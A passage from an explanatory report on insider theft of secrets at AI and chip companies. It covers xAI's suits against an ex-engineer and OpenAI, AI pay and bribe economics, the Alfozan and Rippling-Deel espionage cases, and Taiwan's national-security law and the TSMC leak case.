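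Williams did not face the heavier laws that protect state secrets. His lawyer stressed that the exploits were unclassified "commercial products". John Rowe, a test engineer who spent nearly 40 years at cleared defence contractors, was sentenced to more than ten years in prison for attempting to disclose classified information about Air Force systems to the Russian government, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Williams was sentenced to a little over seven years, though he completed eight sales. Both men worked for private employers, so the difference in their sentences probably has more to do with whether the material was classified than with who employed them. Most of what an AI engineer could sell is unclassified, like Williams's exploits.

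## xAI's lawsuits against a former engineer and OpenAI

When a secret moves from one American AI company to another, the company that lost it usually sues. It can sue the employee who took the secret, the rival that hired the employee, or both. xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok, sued both in 2025. It obtained a court order against Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, within a week of suing him. Its suit against OpenAI failed twice, and xAI has appealed.

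### What xAI accused Li of

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he helped train Grok and had access to every part of the company's technology. xAI paid him partly in shares, and in the summer of 2025 it helped him sell about $7 million of them. He received the last $2.2 million on 25 July.

xAI claimed that on the same day Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. It said he renamed and compressed the files to disguise them and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, and on 1 August he signed a certificate stating that he had returned everything. xAI found the transfer on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from its leak-detection software. That was 17 days after the alleged copying, whereas Google took ten months to find Levandowski's download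 and 19 months to look at Ding's uploads.

According to xAI, Li then met its lawyers twice, with his own criminal defence lawyer present, and admitted in a handwritten statement that he had taken the files and concealed what he had done. He agreed to let investigators search his accounts, but xAI said he did not provide the password to the most important one and then said he couldn't remember it. xAI said he had changed that password on the day the company first wrote to him. It sued on 28 August for trade-secret misappropriation, breach of contract, fraud and violation of a California computer-crime law, and claimed the files could save a competitor billions of dollars in research.

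This is one side's account. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

The day before xAI sued, the FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room and took three phones and several computers. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets lawyer, describes the searches from Li's court filings in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. The government told Li that he was the subject of a criminal investigation, but South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published nearly ten months later, mentions no charge against him.

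### The order against Li

xAI brought its main claim under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 law that lets companies sue over stolen trade secrets in federal court. The owner must show that it had a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. To misappropriate a secret is to acquire it by improper means, or to use or disclose it without consent. The owner only has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, a lower standard than prosecutors must meet. If it succeeds, the court can:

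- issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it;
- award damages for the owner's loss, plus any gain to the defendant that the loss doesn't already cover;
- add up to twice that sum if the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, which can triple the total;
- make a wilful and malicious defendant pay the owner's legal fees.

An owner can also ask for a temporary order before trial. Judge Rita Lin granted one on 2 September 2025, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). She found xAI's evidence strong enough to justify the order but did not decide whether Li was liable.

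A court order required Li to surrender his devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that experts could find and delete xAI's files, and to list every place where he had kept them. Until xAI confirmed that the files were gone, he could not work on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, or discuss the subject with their staff. xAI therefore had some control over how long he stayed out of his profession, although the order was due to expire on 7 October unless the judge or the parties extended it.

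At the hearing, Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue an order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Judge Lin let Li raise that objection to handing over evidence but saw no such problem with the ban on working for competitors. When an engineer faces a lawsuit and a criminal inquiry at once, his answers in the lawsuit may help prosecutors, but the civil court may hold his silence against him.

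### Why the suit against OpenAI failed

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to get at its secrets. Eight engineers and executives had allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession that summer. Most of the claims concerned Li, another engineer called Jimmy Fraiture, and a senior finance executive whom xAI did not name. OpenAI asked the court to throw the case out in its *Notice of Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike Allegations* (2025). The table gives xAI's main claims, OpenAI's replies and what Judge Lin eventually decided about each.

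| xAI's claim | OpenAI's reply | Judge Lin's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Li gave OpenAI confidential information in a presentation on 13 July, while it was recruiting him | The presentation never happened, and xAI did not say which secrets it contained | xAI failed to show that Li disclosed secrets in it, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have |
| An OpenAI recruiter sent Li a link to cloud storage, and the next day he uploaded xAI's source code to his own account | The link led to paperwork about pay and benefits, and Li never sent OpenAI any code | Contact with a recruiter around the time of a download does not show that OpenAI encouraged it |
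| Fraiture copied source code to his own device after accepting OpenAI's offer | xAI itself said he deleted the code before he started at OpenAI | xAI offered no facts showing that he used the code at OpenAI |
| The finance executive took a similar job at OpenAI, dealing with data centres | Having had access to secrets is not the same as misusing them | A court cannot infer that OpenAI benefited just because former staff took similar jobs |

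When a defendant asks for a dismissal at this stage, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Lin therefore never had to examine whether xAI's accusations were true, as heise online's *AI secrets* notes. Her rulings do not clear Li or Fraiture of taking files or show what happened inside OpenAI.

A company can be liable for a stolen secret if it acquires or uses the secret when it knows or should know that somebody obtained it improperly, if it induces someone to steal it, or if its employee uses it at work. Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 because xAI had not supported any of these three grounds. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted by Brittain (2026) in *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now*. Li never worked at OpenAI,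 which withdrew its offer. Daily Journal's *xAI’s lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* reports that neither Li nor Fraiture was an OpenAI employee at the time of the alleged thefts.

Lin gave xAI until 17 March to revise its complaint. She refused its request for a six-month pause to investigate, saying it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). On 15 June she dismissed the revised complaint and barred xAI from filing another. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

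xAI's early success against Li weakened its case against OpenAI. Tishler points out that the order kept Li from starting his new job, which left no basis for claiming that OpenAI had used anything he took. A company that stops a leak in time has little to sue the would-be recipient for. xAI probably still did better this way, since keeping its source code away from a competitor was worth more than the chance of damages years later.

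### Proving that a rival used a secret

If xAI's case had survived dismissal, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the secrets. In an ordinary case, outsiders can often see signs of use. For example, a salesman might leave with a customer list, and six months later his new employer is calling the customers. In a 2015 case about design software, the judge let the claim proceed because the rival's product contained the same unusual bugs as the original.

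Tishler's best precedent for AI is *WeRide v. Huang* (2019). WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused former executives of copying its source code and founding a competitor called AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors used the bumper or the mirror. The court granted an injunction without any direct comparison of the code.

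The same reasoning would be harder to apply to a chatbot. AI companies release models with new abilities all the time, so a sudden improvement isn't suspicious. Tishler adds that developers don't fully understand how their models work, as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted, and asks how a plaintiff could then trace a model's ability to a stolen file.

This probably overstates the problem. A company that used stolen code or a stolen training method would leave traces in its own software, design documents and messages, which could be found without looking inside the model. Getting access to those records is harder, because a plaintiff normally has to state plausible facts about a rival's conduct before a court will order the rival to hand over its files, and those facts are usually in the files. Waymo had an email about Uber's circuit board that a supplier had sent it by mistake,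 but xAI had no comparable evidence.

### Why California lets engineers leave

A company that fears it could never prove a competitor used its secrets might prefer to stop its engineers from joining competitors at all. In many states, it can ask them to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a competitor for some period after leaving. California has refused to enforce these agreements against employees since 1872, with narrow exceptions, such as for people who sell a business.

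Courts in some other states can reach a similar result without an agreement. Under the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", a judge may bar someone from a new job that they could not do without drawing on their old employer's secrets. In the best-known example, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker, the maker of Gatorade, for about five months. The court thought he could not help relying on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans.

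A California appeal court rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Co.* (2002), reasoning that it would turn an ordinary confidentiality agreement into a non-compete, which the state does not allow. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids injunctions that bar people from jobs merely because of what they know, or that override a state's own rules protecting the right to practise a profession.

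Judge Lin did bar Li from generative AI work, but her order differed from the work restrictions California forbids because xAI had evidence of copied files and the ban would end once those files were gone. Li would then be free to join a competitor with everything he remembered, and xAI would struggle to prove that he had passed on a secret from memory.

### What a lawsuit threatens to cost

The threat of damages affects an engineer and a company very differently. A court can only collect what a person has. If Li still had all $7 million from his shares, a judgment of $20 million or $2 billion would take all of it, and tripling either would collect nothing more. He might owe the rest for years, since bankruptcy courts can refuse to cancel debts for wilful and malicious injury.

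The speed at which a lawsuit can interrupt a career probably matters more to an engineer. The court barred Li from his field 39 days after the alleged copying, whereas Ding received his sentence more than four years after his first upload. The court could act so soon in Li's case because xAI was reading its logs.

A company like OpenAI can pay very large damages, so for a company the question is whether they exceed what it gains. Suppose that using a stolen secret is worth *G* to a company, and that there is a chance *p* that a court will make it pay *m* times *G*. Using the secret pays when

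*G* > *p* × *m* × *G*, which is the same as *p* < 1/*m*

If the court only makes the company give back its gain, *m* is 1 and using the secret is profitable unless the company is certain to lose in court. With the largest addition for wilful misconduct, *m* is 3 and using the secret is profitable if the chance of losing is below one in three. These thresholds leave out legal fees, bad publicity and cases where the owner loses more than the thief gains, all of which make theft less attractive. But xAI couldn't get its case to the stage where OpenAI would have had to open its records. If a company never asks for files and receives the secret in conversation, its chance of losing in court is probably well below one in three.

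The law does more to deter companies from handling stolen files. It also gives them a reason to check recruits, because a company can often avoid legal trouble simply by telling new staff to bring nothing with them and dropping anyone who does. OpenAI withdrew its job offer to Li. Uber could not show that it had taken such precautions with Levandowski, and it paid to settle.

xAI also claimed that OpenAI had offered Li and Fraiture "substantial compensation" as an inducement to steal. OpenAI answered that AI researchers are expensive, that xAI had itself offered the two men millions of dollars, and that xAI did not claim their pay exceeded what they were worth without stolen secrets. That seems a fair test for telling a salary from a bribe, but hardly anyone could apply it. When researchers' pay already runs to millions of dollars, an employer that did want to buy secrets could include the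 price in an ordinary job offer. xAI did not establish that OpenAI had done so, and Li would have had other reasons to accept a well-paid job at a larger competitor.

### The case for letting people move

Lawsuits like these also affect people who took nothing. In its complaint against OpenAI, xAI named several former employees but alleged little more about them than that they had changed jobs. OpenAI asked the court to strike those passages and later accused xAI of trying to "bully" former staff. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, but an engineer who sees colleagues named in a lawsuit may well hesitate to leave.

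The act gives defendants some protection, because a court can make a plaintiff who sues in bad faith pay the other side's legal fees. OpenAI invoked this provision in its defence. But such awards are rare. Most courts require proof that the claim had no reasonable basis and that the plaintiff had an improper motive, and the Ninth Circuit has overturned an award where the claim had no merit but nobody had shown a bad motive.

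The broader argument for letting employees move freely between companies comes from the history of Silicon Valley. In 1957 eight employees left the laboratory of William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, to start Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of them, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped the region overtake Boston's cluster of computer firms, because knowledge spread as engineers changed jobs. AI companies have grown in the same way. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and xAI's founding team came largely from rivals such as Google and OpenAI.

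One argument for stricter enforcement is that it protects investment in research. xAI says it has spent billions of dollars on its technology, and a company has less reason to spend that much if it expects competitors to hire away the results. It may also restrict what each engineer is allowed to know, which slows the work. Another argument is that stricter enforcement improves security, because source code an engineer has copied to a personal cloud account is easier for a foreign intelligence service to steal than code on the company's servers, even if the engineer only wanted it for his next job.

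Economists have tried to measure some of these effects:

- Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, used US survey data on college-educated men. Those in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers at a rate about 40% above the sample average. Computer workers elsewhere in California moved about as often, which suggests that state law played a part. But Californians in other industries were no more mobile than people elsewhere, although the same law covers them.
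- Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, studied a change that legislators seem to have made by accident. In 1985 Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes as part of a wider reform. Using patent records to follow inventors from one employer to another, the researchers found that mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to other states that did not enforce non-competes.
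- Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018), in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, compared inventors in states whose courts adopted inevitable disclosure with inventors elsewhere. Inventors' patenting results got worse after adoption. The researchers did not find that reduced mobility explained this. They thought inventors had less reason to impress other employers once moving became harder.
- Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, studied states that strengthened their general trade-secret laws. Research spending rose among larger companies and those in high-technology industries.

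There is fairly good evidence that stricter rules keep people in their jobs, though the Michigan effect is modest. The rules' effect on invention is less clear. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention because a company that can rely on secrecy has less need to patent, and the 2018 study found that this explained part of the decline. Png's result suggests that some protection encourages research, but he studied laws against taking secrets, which restrict employees much less than a rule that bars them from taking a job.

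None of the four studies counted thefts, so they cannot show how much theft a stricter rule would prevent. They do give a reason to prefer orders like the one against Li, which require evidence that a particular person took something, over a rule that would restrict every engineer who knows something valuable.

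## What AI companies pay, and what an insider stands to lose

In the summer of 2025, while Xuechen Li was selling his xAI shares, Facebook's owner, Meta, was trying to hire leading researchers from its competitors. The sums it reportedly offered give a rough idea of what a rival will pay for someone who knows how the best AI systems work. They affect the premise about money in opposite ways, because an engineer with that knowledge could command a large bribe but can also sell those skills lawfully and has a great deal to lose by stealing.

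### Meta's offers

The largest figures came from WIRED, the New York Times and Bloomberg.

| Recipient | Reported package | Reported pay in the first year | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top researchers in general | Up to $300 million over four years | More than $100 million | WIRED |
| Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had worked at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence | $250 million over four years | Up to $100 million | New York Times |
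| Ruoming Pang, a former Apple executive | About $200 million over several years | No figure | Bloomberg |

Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) gives Deitke's figures, and Fortune (2025) gives Pang's and adds that the packages typically combined a salary, a large signing bonus and shares. OODA Loop's *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent* relays WIRED's claims that Meta made at least ten such offers to OpenAI staff and that the first year's shares vested immediately. Promised shares usually vest, or become the employee's own, in stages over several years.

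Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the reports of $300 million packages false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Briefly's *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent* reports that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that not everyone was getting $100 million and that such figures were mainly for leadership roles. His answer suggests that a few offers were that large.

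One senior OpenAI researcher reportedly refused to become Meta's chief scientist, and other candidates turned Meta down because they thought they could achieve more at OpenAI. Someone who refuses a fortune from a competitor for legal work is unlikely to accept a smaller sum for stealing secrets.

### Ordinary engineers, contractors and technicians

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* traces the figure to financial data seen by the Wall Street Journal. For about 4,000 employees, the total would be roughly $6 billion, or 46% of the company's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% across 18 technology companies. Calcalist reports that OpenAI also gave some researchers and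 engineers one-off bonuses in August 2025, some worth several million dollars.

Meta also approached staff at Google and Anthropic, and Meta's rivals poached from it and from one another, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. So OpenAI is probably not the only company that had to raise its pay.

An average is a poor guide to what a typical employee receives, because a few enormous grants can raise it. Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer whom OpenAI hired in July 2025, started on a salary of $325,000, later raised to $385,000, and received $2.2 million in equity. *OpenAI窃听案炸出猛料* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes these figures to CNBC. If the equity vested evenly over four years, a common arrangement, it was worth $550,000 a year, a little over a third of the average.

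Other people with access earn far less. A data-centre technician may handle the machines that store a model's weights, and a contractor may be able to read the same internal documents as a staff engineer. Linwei Ding's lawyers said contractors at Google could do so. A buyer who wants those files has no reason to approach the best-paid person with access first.

Companies can reduce this risk cheaply by limiting access. Axios reported in 2024 that John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, advised AI developers to start by listing their confidential data and everyone who can reach it.

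### What the offers say about the size of a bribe

With a $250 million package, Meta would get a researcher's work and judgement for four years and keep both from its competitors. His existing knowledge of another company's methods might account for only a small part of the price, but even 4% would be $10 million.

A competitor in the United States can usually get much of that knowledge by hiring him, as xAI's failed suit against OpenAI suggests. This must reduce the number of people willing to steal for money, since those who most want to be rich can change jobs instead.

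Hiring engineers lawfully is less useful to some buyers. An engineer may not want to move to another country, and a government may want a source who stays inside the company and can report on its next model as well as its last one. The government may also want weights or code, which it cannot lawfully get by hiring someone.

### Pay as a bond

Gary Becker, whose model of crime gave the condition for when theft pays, and his fellow economist George Stigler asked how a government could stop police officers and inspectors from taking bribes in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). One of their answers was to monitor them and pay them more than they could earn elsewhere. An officer caught taking a bribe would lose the well-paid job, so the extra pay would be a reason to refuse bribes.

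Suppose an official earns *w*, could earn *v* in another job, and receives an offer of a bribe *b*. The chance of detection is *p*. If he is honest, he gets *w*. If he takes the bribe, he gets *w* + *b* when nobody notices, and only *v* when somebody does, since he then loses both the job and the bribe. Honesty pays when

*w* > (1 − *p*)(*w* + *b*) + *p* · *v*

which simplifies to

*w* − *v* > *b* · (1 − *p*) / *p*

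The extra pay, on the left-hand side, must exceed $4 million to outweigh a $1 million bribe if the chance of detection is 20%, and $19 million if the chance is 5%. At 50%, the threshold falls to $1 million. Better monitoring therefore deters an insider as much as a very large pay rise would, and usually costs less.

Paying every official that much would be expensive, so Becker and Stigler also considered a bond. New recruits would hand over money, earn interest on it while employed, and get it back when they retired with a clean record. Anyone caught taking bribes would forfeit it.

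Few people could afford to deposit several million dollars with an employer, and few would trust one that could keep the money by accusing them of wrongdoing. These problems may help explain why companies spend so much on catching dishonest staff when, in simple economic models, a huge penalty and very little monitoring would be enough to deter them. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* mentions a theoretical result in which the ideal punishment is to "burn them in oil", and examines the mismatch between such models and what companies do.

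Unvested shares solve the problem of affording a bond, because the employer provides it. An employee who leaves or is dismissed before the shares vest normally loses them. Suppose an engineer has $5 million in unvested shares and a 20% chance of being caught if he steals. His expected forfeiture is

0.2 × $5 million = $1 million

so a bribe of less than $1 million isn't worth taking, even before he considers prison or his career. If he also has to give up the bribe when caught, as in Becker and Stigler's model, the threshold rises to $1.25 million. A contractor who faces the same 20% chance but has no shares has an expected forfeiture of zero. If losing the contract would cost him six months' pay at $100,000 a year, his expected loss is $10,000.

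| Insider | Shares at risk | Expected forfeiture at a 5% chance of detection | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer with $5 million unvested | $5 million | $250,000 | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| The same engineer after three-quarters has vested | $1.25 million | $62,500 | $250,000 | $625,000 |
| Contractor with no shares | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Like dismissal, forfeiture comes sooner than a conviction and needs less proof, so for a well-paid engineer it may be the most credible part of the expected penalty. But it works only against modest bribes. At a 20% chance of detection, an engineer would need $40 million in unvested shares for forfeiture to outweigh the $10 million bribe suggested above, and hardly any have that much.

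Forfeiture also makes it more expensive to hire an insider openly than to recruit him as a spy. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta offered to compensate people for the equity they gave up by leaving a rival. A rival would have to replace the full $5 million to hire the engineer in the example on those terms, but if it paid him to stay and spy, the payment would have to outweigh only a 20% risk of losing that money.

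### Once the shares have vested

Vested shares belong to the employee, and the company usually has to bring a legal case to recover their value, as Google did for Anthony Levandowski's bonus. Selling the shares makes recovery harder because the employee can spend the cash or move it abroad. xAI claimed that Li copied its files on the day he received the last of the money from his share sales.

The terms companies use to attract staff can therefore weaken the bond. If the first year's shares vest immediately, as WIRED reported of Meta's offers, the employee can steal without risking them. OpenAI has been removing its standard vesting cliff, the initial period during which no shares vest, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI employee stock pay hits record $1.5 million average* (2025). Removing the cliff probably weakens the bond less, since a new employee would still have most of the grant to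 lose.

But letting staff sell some of their shares also relieves financial pressure. An engineer whose wealth is all in shares of a private company may be a millionaire on paper and still struggle to pay a mortgage, which makes a cash bribe more attractive. A company that wants to deter theft would ideally let staff sell enough shares to live comfortably and keep the rest unvested.

### Staying until the shares vest

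Unvested shares give a potential thief a reason to stay at the company, which preserves his access. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer, on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used for confidential meetings, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He is a Saudi citizen and U.S. permanent resident. Colleagues found the device plugged into the back of a television on 30 September, about two days after it was installed. The model sells for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026).

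In a court filing, prosecutors described messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family tried to recruit Alfozan for the kingdom's own AI programme and asked when he would leave OpenAI. Alfozan answered that he would not leave until his shares had vested. Prosecutors did not accuse the royal in the filing of asking him to record anyone or take information, according to 凤凰网.

If his $2.2 million vested evenly over four years, about $1.6 million was still unvested when the recorder appeared. By prosecutors' account, the prospect of losing that money kept him from changing jobs but did not stop him from bugging the room. He may have thought nobody would trace the recorder to him, in which case that prospect would have done little to deter him.

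All of this is unproven. Alfozan pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, and prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets. In November they told the court they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. A week later, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer might well have such material for his work. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that he had wrongly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

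On 24 November Judge Alex Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. He must pay half himself, and three friends guarantee the rest. Such bail applies Becker and Stigler's idea to the risk of flight, since he and his friends lose money if he flees. His trial is due to start in January 2027, but his lawyers plan to seek a delay.

### What a corporate spy costs

The best public evidence of the price of a spy inside a rival company comes from a dispute between Rippling and Deel, which both sell software for paying and managing staff. In March 2025 Rippling sued Deel, claiming that Deel had paid Keith O'Brien, a Rippling employee in Ireland, to pass on confidential information. The information allegedly included sales leads and Rippling's methods for pitching to customers, according to the National Law Review's *Compliance Considerations from Reported DOJ Corporate Espionage Probe*.

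O'Brien confessed in a sworn statement to an Irish court. He said Deel's chief executive, Alex Bouaziz, had recruited him for about €5,000 a month, Reuters reported in April 2025. He had been planning to leave Rippling to work on his own consulting business, he said, but Bouaziz suggested he stay and spy instead. Newcomer's *Alleged Deel Spy Confesses to Coordinating with Deel CEO Alex Bouaziz* quotes him as saying he confessed because a friend had texted him that "the truth will set you free" and a relative had told him to be honest.

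Deel denies that it paid for secrets. It admits one payment of about $6,000 in November 2024, which it says O'Brien requested for living expenses as he prepared to leave Rippling. The money went through a personal account because, Deel says, O'Brien feared that Rippling might be watching his finances. According to Calcalist's *Fresh court documents show Deel admitted $6K payment, rejecting Rippling spy allegations*, Deel also says it refused a later request for money and that nothing he shared was sensitive. Rippling says there were further payments, some in cryptocurrency.

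Deel also attacks O'Brien's credibility, saying Rippling gave him financial incentives and promised to cover his legal liabilities in return for his cooperation. If that is true, he had a reason to tell Rippling's version of events. But he also exposed himself to prosecution by swearing that he was a paid spy.

In February 2026 Judge Charles Breyer allowed Rippling's trade-secret and racketeering claims to go ahead. In September he refused to block O'Brien's testimony, even though O'Brien had declined to answer more than 100 of Deel's questions and requests, partly to avoid incriminating himself. Breyer also sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration (Stan, 2026, *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case*). In a separate Delaware lawsuit, Deel accuses Rippling of spying too.

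The Wall Street Journal reported that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation into Deel and that prosecutors had issued grand jury subpoenas. Deel said it knew of no investigation and would cooperate with the authorities. Stan's report of the September ruling mentions no criminal charges.

The racketeering claim raises the potential penalties for a buyer. Since 2016, trade-secret theft can form part of a racketeering case, according to the National Law Review. A racketeering conviction carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for a single count of trade-secret theft, and a successful civil claim automatically triples the damages. The accuser has to prove a pattern of crimes, so one theft by one engineer would not normally be enough.

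If O'Brien's figure is right, Deel, which investors recently valued at $17.3 billion, paid a spy €60,000 a year and could have paid more. Both sides say O'Brien was planning to leave Rippling, so the threat of losing his job would not have worried him much. At that rate, an engineer with $5 million in unvested shares and a 20% chance of detection would need well over a decade to cover his expected forfeiture, while the contractor with an expected loss of $10,000 would need about two months.

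O'Brien's price is more useful as a guide to what people with little to lose might accept than to what an AI researcher would charge. Sales leads for payroll software are worth far less than a frontier model, and one disputed case cannot establish a market rate. Jinchao Wei, the sailor convicted of espionage, sold manuals to China for even less, though he risked a life sentence.

### Motives that a high salary leaves in place

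Debt can make a well-paid person easy to bribe, and so can expensive tastes, as Peter Williams's case showed. The risk depends on the gap between a person's income and what they need or want to spend, which an employer rarely sees. Security clearance checks partly address this by reviewing people's finances, but money still motivated about half of the Americans in Herbig's study of espionage.

An employee with a grievance may steal secrets for little or no money, because harming the company is part of the reward. Unvested shares still give that employee something to lose, but dismissal or redundancy can take them away just when resentment is greatest. The shares don't deter someone who expects to lose them soon, and that person may still have access to the files.

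The wish to found a company is probably the hardest motive for an employer to counter with pay. A founder may own a large share of a business worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which a salary can't easily match. Levandowski left Google despite a $120 million bonus.

Unvested shares also do little to deter people who are leaving to start a company or take another job. They forfeit those shares by leaving, whether or not they take any files, so the theft puts no additional shares at risk. A company protects itself better against people like Levandowski, Xiaolang Zhang and Ding by checking what they copied in their last months than by offering them more shares.

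## Treating company secrets as national-security secrets: Taiwan and the United States

Companies can monitor their staff and withhold employees' shares, but longer prison sentences require a change in the law. Taiwan made that change in 2022, when it amended its National Security Act to treat the theft of certain company secrets as a threat to the state. Its largest company, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and Apple, so the theft of a manufacturing process could hurt the whole economy. The United States has not changed its prison terms for trade-secret theft since 1996, but it has recently begun to punish foreign buyers of stolen secrets.

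### What Taiwan's law covers

The amended act protects trade secrets in "national core key technologies". According to 全國法規資料庫's *國家安全法* (2022), the text in Taiwan's official database of laws, a technology must meet three conditions:

- Its loss to a foreign country, China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force would seriously harm national security, industrial competitiveness or economic development.
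- It needs control because of a treaty, national defence or the protection of critical infrastructure, or else it can give Taiwan a leading technology or make an important industry much more competitive.
- The cabinet has publicly announced that it qualifies.

A purely commercial technology can therefore qualify. The legislature passed the amendments in May 2022, but they took effect only in December 2023, after the government had published a list of 22 technologies (Taipei Times, 2023). The list included methods for making chips of 14 nanometres and below, where smaller numbers mean more advanced chips (Chuang and Lin, *Taiwan to ban 22 national core key technologies from illegal outflow*). The government later added ten more technologies (Chuang and Hsiao, *Taiwan tightens tech export controls, adds 10 key technologies to protection list*).

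| Crime | What prosecutors must prove | Prison term | Possible fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a core technology for a foreign party | The person wrongfully took, copied, used or leaked the secret for a foreign state, China, Hong Kong, Macau or a hostile foreign force, or for a body that one of them set up or controls | 5–12 years | NT$5 million to NT$100 million (about $155,000 to $3.1 million) |
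| Stealing a core technology for use abroad | The person did any of these things, intending that somebody would use the secret in a foreign country, China, Hong Kong or Macau | 3–10 years | NT$5 million to NT$50 million |
| Leaking official secrets for a foreign party | The person passed on secret official documents or information for one of the same parties | 1–7 years | Up to NT$10 million |

An editorial in the Taipei Times pointed out an oddity in this act: someone who steals a chipmaking process faces a longer sentence than someone who leaks official secrets. The comparison is incomplete because other Taiwanese laws cover military and classified information, but it is the reverse of the gap assumed in the 2021 argument.

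The law also avoids two problems that American prosecutors had with Linwei Ding. A Taiwanese judge doesn't need to estimate the secret's value to impose a long sentence, because the minimum term depends on the type of technology. And the crime of theft for use abroad requires no link to a foreign government. Ding plainly meant to use Google's designs in China, which would have been enough under Taiwan's law if such designs were on its list.

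Courts can reduce the sentence of a thief who confesses during the investigation and at every trial, and can waive the sentence if the confession exposes accomplices. Each conspirator therefore has a reason to confess before the others do.

Taiwan has also applied some of the controls used in state programmes to private employees. The law firm Lee and Li's summary, *Amendments to the National Security Act*, explains that people need official permission to travel to mainland China if they work on core technologies with enough government funding, or have done so in the past three years.

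### The TSMC case

Chen Li-ming was an engineer at a TSMC factory before he joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, the local subsidiary of a Japanese company that sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. He wanted to help his new employer sell TSMC more machines for its advanced processes.

From August 2023, Chen Li-ming repeatedly asked two old acquaintances at TSMC, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, to open internal files on their work laptops so he could photograph the screens with his phone, according to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no access to the database, so he logged in with an unwitting colleague's account. He took photographs between May 2024 and June 2025 and sent them to Chen Li-ming.

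The secrets concerned the machines that etch patterns into silicon for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Prosecutors said Tokyo Electron could use the secrets to test and improve its own equipment, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that the court found Chen Li-ming was trying to do well in his job. Reports of the case mention no bribes.

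TSMC noticed irregularities and went to the authorities on 8 July 2025, nearly two years after the first photographs were taken. Photographing a screen creates no file transfer for leak-detection software to flag, but a company can still log who opened the document.

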